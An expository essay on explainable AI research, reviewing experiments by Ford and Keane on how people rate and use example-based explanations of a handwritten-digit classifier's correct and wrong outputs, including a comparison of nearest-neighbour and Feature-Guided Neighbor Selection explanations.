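# Why people rate explanations of a model's errors as less helpful than explanations of its correct predictions

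## Explanations of a classifier's output and how people rate them

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and it misclassifies a picture when it assigns the wrong class. For example, a neural network might label a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the system might explain this output by showing three 0s from the network's training data that all look a good deal like 6s. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments, with 349 people, on how such explanations by example affect how people perceive a classifier.

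People rate explanations of this kind as clearly less helpful when the output is wrong than when it is right. Ford and Keane found this difference with two sets of handwritten digits in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (2022), and again with a new way of choosing the examples in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025). The difference was about 0.7 to 1.3 points on a five-point scale.

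A helpfulness rating is a person's own score for how helpful an explanation was. The helpfulness gap is the mean rating for explanations of correct outputs minus the mean rating for explanations of wrong ones.

The digits in these experiments come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten numerals, which many models classify with more than 99 per cent accuracy. A neural network learns the task from labelled images by adjusting numerical weights on the connections between its layers. Nobody can tell from those weights why the network produced a particular output, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build separate procedures to explain outputs.

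### Kinds of explanation

Most of the explanations that researchers test on people are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the output and leaves the model unchanged. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, contrast this with transparency, which concerns how a system reached its answer. A post-hoc explanation supplies evidence for the answer, even when the answer is wrong. For the 6 that the model classified as a 0, it supplies evidence for a 0.

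An example-based explanation shows training items that resemble the input. If a classifier detects a tumour in a medical scan, the system might show earlier scans with the same diagnosis. A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affected the output, such as one region of the scan. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods for making these maps, including LIME. This widely used method alters parts of the image and records how the output changes.

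A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) shows an 8 that a network labelled as a 3, next to a synthetic variant that the network would have labelled as an 8. The paper associates examples with "Why?" and counterfactuals with "Why not?". Someone looking at the misread 6 could reasonably ask either question. The three 0s relate to why the network chose 0, whereas an altered 6 that the network labels correctly would relate to why it did not choose 6.

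### The twin system

Examples like the three 0s come from a twin system, which pairs a neural network with a simpler program, a nearest-neighbour search, that works on the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the search finds similar past cases to explain them. In Keane and Kenny's example, a network predicts a house's price, and the search returns houses with similar features that sold for about as much.

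The twin system uses the network to determine which features count when comparing images. Each feature of an image has an activation, a number for how strongly that feature is present, and a weight on its connection to the predicted class. The feature's contribution to the output is its activation multiplied by its weight. The system compares the contributions for the new image with those for the training images and returns the nearest training images, three in these experiments.

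Suppose one feature responds to a closed loop and another to a stroke at the top left, and both have activation 2 in the misread 6. If the loop has a weight of 3 for class 0 and the stroke has a weight of 0.1, their contributions are 6 and 0.2. The search will then favour training images with a similar loop, and the stroke will hardly affect it, although a human reader recognises the figure as a 6 by that stroke.

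Many other example-based methods compare activations alone. According to Keane and colleagues, weighting the activations by their connections to the predicted class finds neighbours that the network places in the same class as the new image, for similar reasons. A viewer therefore sees a 6 that was misread as a 0 beside three 0s, whereas a correctly classified 6 appears beside three other 6s.

Keane and Kenny state that the method works only under certain conditions. The network must be reasonably accurate, and the weights taken from it for the search must match what it really does. The neighbours must not be related to the new case in too complicated a way, and the user needs enough expertise to see the connection. The last two conditions depend partly on the user, so a faithful search can still produce an explanation that some users cannot use.

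### Faithfulness, plausibility and the two tasks that an error sets

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If someone had picked the three 0s by eye for their likeness to the 6, viewers might find them persuasive, but the images would carry no information about the network. Conversely, the twin system might return 0s whose contributions match those of the 6 almost exactly, and a viewer might see no likeness.

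Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the program's reasoning. They argue that people cannot check faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If so, people's ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, so a low rating for the three 0s is not evidence that the 0s misrepresent the network.

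Researchers estimate faithfulness by other means, such as erasing the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that all such tests are proxies with differing assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that a model's wrong predictions should be as interpretable as its right ones. The network reached its wrong answer, 0, by the same kind of arithmetic it applies to every other image, so the error alone does not rule out a faithful explanation.

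However, people may want something different from an explanation when the model is wrong. Error detection is noticing that an output is wrong, and error diagnosis is finding out why the model produced it. Anyone who reads Arabic numerals can detect the mistake about the 6 without help, but diagnosing it is harder. The three 0s suggest that the training data contain some oddly drawn 0s and that the network treats the 6 as one more of them. The viewer still has to guess, from how the images look, which feature they share in the network's computations.

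Ford and Keane describe their task as a lightweight form of debugging. Debugging usually includes finding the cause of a fault, but their participants only had to detect errors by assessing whether each output was correct. Detecting errors is difficult when the script is unfamiliar, and the example images could plausibly help in that case.

### What experiments ask people to do

The simplest measure is the helpfulness rating. In Ford and Keane's first experiment, each participant saw an image, the network's label and three neighbours, and rated the explanation from 1 to 5. This rating records how helpful the participant found the explanation, which a performance test cannot measure, but it does not show that the participant learned anything.

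Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, showed that people can be equally satisfied with explanations that differ in usefulness. Their 189 participants tried to choose the best ages at which to claim US Social Security payments. After each practice decision, one group received an informative explanation, a second received a "placebic" one with no new information, and a third received none. All then faced ten new scenarios without help. The group given informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group, yet the two reported equal satisfaction. Compared with the group given no explanations, it earned significantly more bonus money but did not make significantly smaller errors. The participants were learning a task, however, and had no classifier's mistakes to inspect.

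Experimenters can also ask people how correct the output is. Ford and Keane had participants rate each classification from "I disagree strongly" (1) to "I agree strongly" (5) that it was correct. This measures perceived correctness, which is how correct a person thinks the output is, whether or not it is. The ratings can show doubt that a yes-or-no question would miss, and whether explanations make errors seem more correct than they are. A rating of 3 for the misread 6 is ambiguous, though, because the person may think the figure falls between a 6 and a 0, or may not know which it is.

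To measure error detection, the experimenter has to compare the person's verdict with the truth. Ford and Keane did this by recoding the same ratings, counting 4 or 5 as identifying the output as correct and 1 or 2 as identifying it as an error. Unlike the original ratings, the recoded ones can be marked right or wrong. Showing that the explanation helped requires a comparison group, since a literate adult will recognize the 6 without it. This measure also doesn't test whether people can diagnose the error.

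Explanations can also help users judge a model's outputs without describing the model faithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme case, a system that classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would misdescribe the model every time. In this system, a large gap in helpfulness between explanations of correct outputs and explanations of errors would be a useful warning signal, and closing it by making the explanations of errors look nicer would leave users worse off.

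Prediction tests come closer to measuring whether a person understands the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. For the misread 6, the right response is "0". In a related test, counterfactual simulation, people see the model's output for one input and predict its output for an altered version. They might be asked whether the network would still output "0" if the loop of the 6 were smaller.

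In these tests, a person who knows nothing about the network can score 99 per cent by naming the true digit every time, if the network is 99 per cent accurate. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore balanced their test items between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. They also left the items they had explained out of the forward test, because an explanation often reveals the output, as three 0s beside an image would. And they measured accuracy both before and after people saw explanations. Neither of Ford and Keane's experiments includes a prediction test, so we cannot tell from their data whether participants learned anything about when the network would fail.

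People who can predict a classifier's decisions may still not understand how it makes them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series, a task in which everyday knowledge could not help them. Some participants predicted its decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Such a person could anticipate an error and still be wrong about its cause. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, had already warned against relying on either ratings or simplified tests like this one to judge how well explanations help people who work with a system.

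Another problem with the helpfulness rating is that the word "helpful" leaves open what the explanation should help with. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how anyone can evaluate an explanation without a specific goal, and gave identifying errors as one example. They wrote that a general evaluation would ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether the prediction was correct. Ratings that drop whenever the output is wrong do not meet that ideal, unless the explanations of errors really are worse.

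Which explanation is best can also depend on its purpose. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared written and graphical versions of a language model's reasoning in a study of 204 participants. For both verbal and visual problems, people preferred the version that left their trust less well matched to the model's reliability.

People may give the three 0s a score of 2 for different reasons, which the average doesn't distinguish. One person may not have been persuaded by the images that the 6 was a 0. Another may have seen the error at once and not needed the images. A third may have studied them closely and still not understood why the network made the error.

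## An experiment with familiar and unfamiliar digits

In their 2022 experiment, Ford and Keane tested whether people understand explanations differently when they know less about the subject. Their motivating example was a hospital, where a consultant and a student doctor may draw different conclusions from the same scan and explanation. The experiment used one group of people rather than separate groups of experts and novices. Everyone saw two kinds of handwritten digit: Arabic numerals, which English-speaking adults have read since childhood, and the numerals of Kannada, an Indian script that the researchers expected the participants not to know.

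This approach draws on research into perceptual skill. As Ford and Keane note, Searston and Tangen found that fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at matching fingerprints, but no better with upside-down faces. This kind of expertise is specific to a domain, so the same person can be an expert on one set of images and a novice on another.

Kannada is the official language of the Indian state of Karnataka and has nearly 60 million speakers. *Kannada-MNIST* (Prabhu, 2019) provides 70,000 images of handwritten Kannada digits in the same format as MNIST, taken from sheets that volunteers in Bangalore filled in. An English reader may misread these digits, because the Kannada 7 looks much like a Western 2 and people write the Kannada 6 in two quite different ways. Someone who doesn't know the script can see that two figures look different but can't tell whether they are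 different numbers.

### What the participants did

Ford and Keane used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to recruit 96 adult native English speakers living in the United States, the United Kingdom or Ireland. They trained the network separately on each set of digits. It was about 96 per cent accurate on both, so they had to run it several times to collect enough errors. They chose 21 images from each set, 12 that the network had classified correctly and 9 that it had misclassified. For each image, the twin system supplied three nearest neighbours as the explanation.

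They also tried to make the two sets comparable. They used a standard index of structural similarity to measure how closely each image and each neighbour resembled the average image of its class. The MNIST and Kannada materials did not differ significantly on this measure.

Participants worked through the two scripts in separate blocks. Half began with MNIST and half with Kannada, and the order did not affect the results. Before each block, they saw the average image of each digit with its written name and learned that people write the symbols in different ways. So they knew a little about Kannada digits when they started, but only from a single standard form of each.

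For each image, participants then rated how correct the label was and how helpful the explanation was, both on the same page. Ford and Keane also recorded the time spent on each page and gave participants questionnaires on trust and satisfaction after each block.

### The two helpfulness gaps

The table gives the averages for the four kinds of item. The correct verdicts column shows how often participants accepted a correct output or recognised an error.

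| Output | Helpfulness (1–5) | Perceived correctness (1–5) | Correct verdicts | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, correct | 4.77 | 4.80 | nearly 100% | 11.54 |
| MNIST, wrong | 3.49 | 2.15 | 77% | 15.38 |
| Kannada, correct | 4.37 | 4.26 | 90% | 13.26 |
| Kannada, wrong | 3.71 | 3.15 | 43% | 15.43 |

The helpfulness gap was 1.28 points for MNIST and 0.66 for Kannada, so it was about twice as large for the digits that people could read. Even the lower ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so on average people did not consider the explanations of errors useless.

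Ford and Keane report a significant interaction between the script and the correctness of the output, meaning that the effect of an error on the helpfulness rating depended on which script people saw. A wrong output lowered the rating by 1.28 points for one script and by 0.66 for the other. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance if the two drops were equal. The interaction was also sizeable, accounting for 36 per cent of the variation that remained after the analysis had set aside its other effects.

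The gap was smaller for Kannada than for MNIST because explanations of correct outputs were rated 0.40 points lower and explanations of errors 0.22 points higher. Ford and Keane found the first difference significant but report no test of the second. Explanations of correct MNIST outputs were also rated close to the maximum of 5, so the scale may understate the gap for familiar digits.

### Detecting the errors

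People found errors on the unfamiliar digits much harder to judge. They gave misclassified MNIST digits an average correctness rating of 2.15, which is mild disagreement with the network, and misclassified Kannada digits 3.15, which is close to neutral. After recoding these ratings as verdicts, Ford and Keane found that participants had recognised 77 per cent of the MNIST errors and 43 per cent of the Kannada errors.

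Ford and Keane seem to have left ratings of 3, where the participant took no side, out of their percentages. With 96 participants and 12 correct outputs per script, there should be 1,152 verdicts on correct outputs for each script, but the percentages use 1,144 for MNIST and 1,097 for Kannada. If Ford and Keane did the same for errors, participants flagged fewer than 43 per cent of all the Kannada errors they saw. But participants were not simply guessing, because they rejected only 10 per cent of the correct Kannada outputs.

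People took longer to respond to errors than to correct outputs in both scripts, by 3.84 seconds for MNIST and 2.17 for Kannada. They spent almost exactly the same time on Kannada errors as on MNIST errors, although they judged the Kannada errors much less accurately. Ford and Keane suggest a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and write that people accepted the Kannada errors quickly. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because the average time for Kannada errors, 15.43 seconds, is the longest of the four. It seems more likely that something about these items made people hesitate without leading them to call the output wrong. The times also cover both ratings, so people may have spent some of the extra time deciding how helpful the explanation was.

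Trust did not follow performance either. The questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust between the scripts, although people had missed more than half of the errors in one of them.

### Higher ratings where people missed more errors

The two rows for wrong outputs show that people caught far fewer errors in Kannada but rated the explanations of the Kannada errors slightly higher, at 3.71 against 3.49. If the ratings measured how much the neighbours helped people detect errors, we would expect the Kannada ratings to be lower.

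Ford and Keane propose that the ratings depend on how easy the task is. People may find explanations more helpful "just because they can readily identify them as correct". This accounts well for a result that Ford and Keane call counter-intuitive. Explanations of correctly classified MNIST digits got the highest ratings, even though an English reader needs the least help with them.

Ease alone does not explain the ratings for errors. Kannada errors were the hardest items by the study's measures, with the fewest correct verdicts and the longest times, so on ease alone their explanations should have received the lowest ratings. The second half of Ford and Keane's suggestion, about identifying an output as correct, fits better. Across the four kinds of item, average helpfulness follows the same order as average perceived correctness, and each one-point drop in perceived correctness goes with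 a drop of about half a point in helpfulness. Four averages are weak evidence for a general rule, and they do not show that the same person's two ratings moved together. Still, the pattern could help explain the ratings for Kannada errors, since people who think a misread digit is correct have little reason to rate its explanation lower.

Suppose that people gave one average rating to explanations of errors they caught and another to explanations of errors they accepted, and that each average was the same for both scripts. A rough calculation from the published figures then gives about 3.3 for caught errors and 4.0 for accepted ones. On these assumptions, explanations of Kannada errors were rated higher because people accepted more of those errors. But 4.0 is still below the 4.37 for correct Kannada outputs, so mistaking errors for correct outputs would not fully explain the gap. Helpfulness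 ratings broken down by verdict would have settled the matter, but Ford and Keane do not report them.

### Limits of the experiment

Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours helped people judge correct Kannada outputs but did not improve their detection of errors. Their data support neither conclusion, because nobody in the experiment judged the Kannada digits without these explanations. Earlier experiments on MNIST included a group without explanations, but they used only familiar digits.

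Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, made a comparison of this kind with photographs. All participants saw a network's label and its confidence score, and some also saw the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. On everyday objects, people with neighbours caught 63.3 per cent of the errors and people without them caught 60.8 per cent. On dog breeds, which most people know less well, people with neighbours caught only 33.0 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for people without them. People with neighbours also accepted more of the correct labels for dogs, so they seem to have become readier to agree with the network whether it was right or wrong. The same thing happened with dog photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the neighbours shown with these altered photographs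 were often of a breed almost identical to the true one. Explanations might have the same effect with Kannada digits, in which case people would have caught more than 43 per cent of the errors without them. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test digits or ask for helpfulness ratings.

The share of errors was also unrealistically high, as 43 per cent of the outputs that participants saw were wrong, compared with about 4 per cent in the network's normal use. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1 per cent of them on average. This suggests that people would miss more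 of a network's errors if it seldom failed. The experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!* suggest the opposite, because people rated MNIST errors as more clearly wrong when errors were rare (the correctness rating was 1.23 when 3 per cent of outputs were wrong and 1.93 when 30 per cent were). Neither set of experiments measured helpfulness, so the effect of rarer errors on the gap remains unknown.

The comparison between scripts does not isolate familiarity, either. No Kannada readers took part, and some of the difficulty may come from the digits themselves. Prabhu built the Kannada test set from the eight volunteers whose writing differed most from what a network trained on MNIST could recognise, because a random split had made the task too easy. A group of Kannada readers judging the same 42 images would have shown whether the smaller gap comes from the reader or from the script. The size of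 the Kannada gap may also be unstable, since it was more than a point when Ford and Keane tested other participants and items in 2025.

In other tasks, familiarity has had mixed effects. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, prior knowledge of a claim mostly made no difference to how people judged the explanations, except that people with no prior knowledge rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than no explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured accuracy instead of ratings. It found that people who had no idea how to solve a problem judged a language model's answer much more accurately with an explanation, while people who knew the answer at once were most accurate without one. Both studies recorded how well people knew a single claim or question, which is narrower than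 knowing how to read a script.

Ford and Keane tested only one type of explanation, which presents evidence for the network's answer. Such evidence is awkward to show someone who has already noticed that the answer is wrong. Saliency maps or counterfactuals might produce a larger or smaller gap in ratings.

Finally, the images that the network misclassified may have been odder than the others. Prabhu found stray marks and broken strokes in many of the Kannada digits that a network got wrong. In MNIST, even the official label can be doubtful. Zhao, Kleinhans and colleagues (2019), in *Capsule Networks with Max-Min Normalization*, polled 120 people on the 17 test images that a vote of three networks had misclassified. On six of them, most people preferred the networks' label, and 82 per cent read one digit labelled 5 as a 6. Those networks were far more accurate than Ford and Keane's, so their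 few errors were probably stranger than the ones in this experiment, but the problem is of the same kind. A badly drawn digit may be hard to compare with its neighbours, whatever label the network gives it. Ford and Keane's matching does not rule this out, because the test they report compares MNIST with Kannada, not correct outputs with wrong ones. A fairer test would compare the errors with equally odd digits that the network had classified correctly.

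## Showing more typical examples

In the 2022 experiment, people who could not read Kannada recognised only 43 per cent of the network's errors. Ford and Keane suggested that such people need explanations that show how much the characters within a class normally vary. Ford's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), introduced one redesign, the Altered Neighbours Method. Ford and Keane released another, Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection (FGNS), in a July 2025 workshop paper.

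When the network makes an error, the twin system's neighbours can be borderline cases, like the three 0s beside the misread 6, and their resemblance to the misread image can make the wrong label easier to believe. FGNS instead shows typical members of the class that the network chose. The misread 6 would appear beside three cleanly drawn 0s, so the viewer could see more easily that it does not belong with them. Ford and Keane had some reason to expect typical examples to suit people, because those who edited misclassified images in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) tended to make them more like a typical member of a class.

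### How the method selects its examples

FGNS leaves the network unchanged. It identifies which parts of an image matter for each class, then looks for training images that are typical in those parts.

The method begins with LIME, a saliency method described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME divides a picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels, and makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. The network classifies every copy. LIME then fits a simple formula that estimates the network's confidence in the class by adding up the weights of the visible patches. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fitting. A patch gets a large positive weight if confidence tends to drop when the patch is greyed out. Ford and Keane used 500 altered copies of each digit image and kept the patches with the largest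 weights.

The way the program divides the image into patches limits what LIME can find. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines this problem for scanned pages. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a network that labels sepia photographs "retro". No single patch accounts for that label, because the tint covers the whole picture. If a network relied on the slant or thickness of someone's handwriting, LIME could miss it for the same reason.

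Patches from a single image provide little information about a class, so FGNS pools patches from 1,000 training images of that class. It keeps those that recur often or overlap well from one image to the next. Two patches overlap well if the area they share is at least half the total area they cover. FGNS then turns each remaining patch into a mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 for every pixel inside the patch and a 0 for every pixel outside.

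According to Ford and Keane, FGNS then uses SAGE to check how much each mask matters to the class as a whole. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE to measure how much each feature contributes to a model's performance over an entire dataset. SAGE adds each feature to many different subsets of the other features and averages the improvement. Covert and colleagues explain that removing one feature at a time is not enough, because if two features carry the same information, the model can do without either one, and both will look unimportant.

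The check that Ford and Keane describe sounds simpler than SAGE. FGNS neutralises each patch, measures the change in the network's confidence across images of the class, and discards patches that make little difference. If it neutralises only one patch at a time, it could discard two patches on the same stroke, because the network can still use one when the other is neutralised.

Some of the remaining masks may be near-duplicates. FGNS uses K-means clustering to sort them by shape into seven groups and keeps the highest-scoring mask from each. It also drops masks that overlap by 0.8 or more, which leaves at most seven per class.

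Next, FGNS builds a prototype, a picture of a typical member of the class, by taking the median brightness of each pixel over all the training images of the class. A stroke therefore appears only where about half or more of the images have ink, so unusual flourishes disappear.

### The ranking formula

Finally, FGNS gives each candidate image N from the predicted class a score, or loss, for how far it departs from the prototype P inside the masks:

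L(N) = ρ × Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

N − P is the difference in brightness at each pixel. The symbol ⊙ multiplies this difference by the mask Mᵢ pixel by pixel, which sets everything outside the mask to zero. The double bars and the square together square the remaining differences and add them up, and Σ adds the totals for all the masks. Ford and Keane set the constant ρ to 1. As they write the formula, ρ multiplies every score equally, so another value would not change the order. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

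Here is an invented case with images of only four pixels and a single mask. Brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prototype | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Candidate A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Candidate B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| New image | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Inside the mask, candidate A differs from the prototype by 0.1 at pixel 1 and not at all at pixel 2, so its loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Candidate B differs by 0.5 at both pixels, so its loss is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. FGNS therefore ranks A above B. Without the mask, it would rank B higher, because A's differences at pixels 3 and 4 would raise A's loss to 0.90.

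B is also much more similar to the new image. The squared differences between the new image and B add up to 0.02, compared with 1.06 for A, so a nearest-neighbour search on pixels would choose B. The twin system compares feature contributions instead of pixels, but it also searches for examples similar to the new image.

### Whether the examples explain the output

The new image does not appear in the formula. Its label determines which class FGNS searches, and the image itself may affect the list of candidates. Ford and Keane's description of this list is unclear. In one place they write that FGNS ranks all the training images in the predicted class. In another they write that the twin system first retrieves candidates that resemble the new image, and FGNS then reorders them.

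If FGNS ranks the whole class, every image that the network labels 0 will appear beside the same three 0s, whether it is a neat 0 or a misread 6. If FGNS reorders a shortlist, the examples depend partly on the new image, but less so as the shortlist grows. Ford and Keane do not give the shortlist's length.

For Ribeiro and colleagues, explaining a prediction means helping people understand how the parts of that particular input relate to the output. Three fixed 0s cannot do this for the misread 6. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, would call the 0s typical examples, which share the input's prediction but need not share its features. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) likewise classifies prototypes as global explanations, which describe a class or a dataset, and similar examples as explanations of a single prediction. A poster by Ford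 and Keane similarly describes the purpose of FGNS as showing "what the predicted class should look like".

Seeing what a class should look like can help people detect an error, but it may make the error harder to diagnose. The twin system's odd-looking 0s at least give a clue to the cause of the error, and FGNS replaces them with neat ones.

The examples also reveal less about the network than the long procedure might suggest. The masks depend on the network, but the prototype is a median of pixels that anyone could compute without it. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, recommends testing whether a prediction changes when the prototype behind it is removed. That test suits networks that use prototypes to make their predictions. Removing an FGNS prototype could not change the prediction, because the network has already made it. The same is true of the twin system's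 neighbours, although the twin system does use the network's feature contributions for the particular image. Ford and Keane report no faithfulness test for FGNS.

Ford and Keane did test how typical the examples were. On 100 test images, half of them misclassified, the FGNS examples were further from the new image than the twin system's neighbours (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). The second result was almost certain in advance, because FGNS selects images that are close to the prototype within the masks. Ford and Keane also report that the FGNS examples cluster more tightly around the prototype and vary less, but both findings describe the spread of the same distances, once as a standard deviation and once as a variance. The tests confirm that FGNS does what its designers intended, but they cannot show that its examples reflect the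 network's own representation of the class.

### Faster and more accurate judgements

For the user study, Ford and Keane recruited 98 native English speakers through Prolific and randomly assigned them to see either the twin system's nearest neighbours or FGNS examples. After an introduction with pictures of Kannada digits, participants judged 36 items from six classes that the network often confused. The network had misclassified half of these items. Participants gave the same two ratings as in 2022 and, at the end, answered questions about trust and satisfaction.

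| | Nearest neighbours | FGNS |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived correctness of correct outputs (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Perceived correctness of errors (1–5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Share of accurate judgements | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Share of inaccurate judgements | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Seconds per item | 15.68 | 12.93 |

People who saw FGNS examples rated errors as 0.34 points less correct than the other group did, and rated correct outputs almost the same. Ford and Keane wanted this pattern, because an explanation that only made people more suspicious would have lowered both ratings. The improvement is moderate, at about 0.6 of the standard deviation between participants, and hardly larger than the difference between the two experiments. People shown nearest neighbours rated Kannada errors 3.15 on average in 2022 and 2.83 here, so the choice of digits and participants may matter about as much as the design of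 the explanation.

Accurate judgements rose from 65 to 70 per cent, which is about two more items out of 36. The accurate and inaccurate shares do not add up to 100 per cent in either group, probably because Ford and Keane again left out ratings of 3, which would account for the missing 13 or 14 per cent.

These shares combine correct outputs and errors, so they do not show how many errors people caught. We can roughly estimate this by assuming that both groups accepted 90 per cent of the correct outputs, as participants did for Kannada in 2022. People would then have caught about 40 per cent of the errors with nearest neighbours and 50 per cent with FGNS. That gain would be worthwhile, but people would still miss half of the errors.

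The FGNS group was also about 18 per cent faster, so its extra accuracy did not come from spending longer on each item. Ford and Keane found no significant difference in this speed-up between correct outputs and errors. If FGNS showed the same three images every time a label recurred, people may have been faster simply because they had seen the examples before.

As in the 2022 study, no participants judged the digits without seeing examples. If the twin system's neighbours made people worse at catching errors, as nearest neighbours did with dog breeds in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, FGNS may have undone some of that harm without making people better at catching errors than they would be with no examples.

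The study also lacks a group that saw typical digits chosen without the network. Baer and colleagues point out that people can often solve image tasks by looking, even when the explanation is poor. Someone who has never seen Kannada can still compare a digit with three neat examples and notice a missing stroke. A printed chart with a few good examples of each digit might work as well as FGNS, and it would need neither LIME nor SAGE.

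### The helpfulness gap did not shrink

People caught more errors with FGNS but did not find its explanations of errors more helpful. Explanations of errors had an average helpfulness rating of 3.11 with FGNS and 3.27 with nearest neighbours. Explanations of correct outputs averaged 4.33 in one group and 4.42 in the other.

Ford and Keane analysed these ratings with an analysis of variance. This produces a statistic, F, which compares the variation associated with a factor, such as whether the output was correct, with the remaining variation. If the factor made no difference, F would usually be close to 1. For correct outputs versus errors, F was 300.31, and the probability of a value that large by chance was below 0.001.

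They also report partial eta squared, which is the variation due to the effect divided by the sum of that variation and the leftover variation. We can calculate it from F and its second degrees-of-freedom figure (98): 300.31 / (300.31 + 98) = 0.754. This value means that the gap in ratings was large compared with how much it varied from person to person. It does not mean that correctness explained three quarters of all the differences in ratings, because the analysis first set aside how generous each person was in general. If people's individual gaps followed a bell curve, these figures imply that about 19 in 20 participants gave lower ratings to explanations of errors.

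The gap did not differ significantly between the two designs (F = 0.414, p = 0.521, partial eta squared = 0.004). If the designs had equal gaps, a difference at least this large would turn up about half the time.

Ford and Keane do not state which group rated correct outputs 4.33 and which rated them 4.42, but their statistics suggest that the lower rating belongs to FGNS. In that case, the gap between ratings for correct outputs and errors is 1.22 points for FGNS and 1.15 for nearest neighbours, a difference of 0.07. If the ratings are the other way round, the gaps are 1.31 and 1.06, a difference of 0.25. The two F values together imply a difference of about 0.09, which is consistent with 0.07 after allowing for rounding. FGNS would then have received slightly lower helpfulness ratings for both correct outputs and errors, though Ford and Keane do not report whether its ratings were significantly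 lower overall.

A study can be too small to detect a real difference, so a non-significant result does not rule one out. Using the published figures, we estimate a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from a gap about 0.2 points smaller with FGNS to one nearly 0.4 points larger. FGNS may have narrowed the gap slightly, but the gap was more than a point, and most of it remained.

It is slightly unclear whether the study had 98 or 100 participants. The text and the abstract give 98. But in a two-group analysis like this, the second degrees-of-freedom figure is the number of participants minus two, so the reported value of 98 implies 100 participants. The degrees of freedom for the trust questionnaire also imply 100. Perhaps someone copied the degrees of freedom as the sample size. A difference of two participants would hardly affect an F of 300.

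### Better detection without better ratings

Helpfulness ratings for errors were 0.16 points lower with FGNS, but they should have been higher if they measured how much an explanation helped people detect errors. Anyone choosing between the two designs by ratings would have had no reason to prefer FGNS, and would have missed its gains in speed and accuracy.

However, participants could not easily notice those gains. Each person saw only one design, so nobody could compare FGNS with nearest neighbours. Ford and Keane do not mention telling participants which of their judgements were right, and without that information a person could not know that they had got two more items correct. People could compare only the explanations they saw, and among those, the explanations of correct outputs would have looked like the clearer matches. A fairer test of whether ratings respond to better detection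 would have the same people use both designs and learn how well they did with each.

The ratings for errors fit a pattern in the 2022 results, where each one-point drop in perceived correctness went with a drop of about half a point in helpfulness. FGNS lowered the perceived correctness of errors by 0.34 points, so helpfulness should have dropped by about 0.17, and it dropped by 0.16. The match may be a coincidence, since the FGNS group also rated explanations of correct outputs as slightly less helpful, even though it considered those outputs just as correct as the other group did. But if the pattern is real, an explanation that exposes errors more clearly will tend to get lower ratings for doing so.

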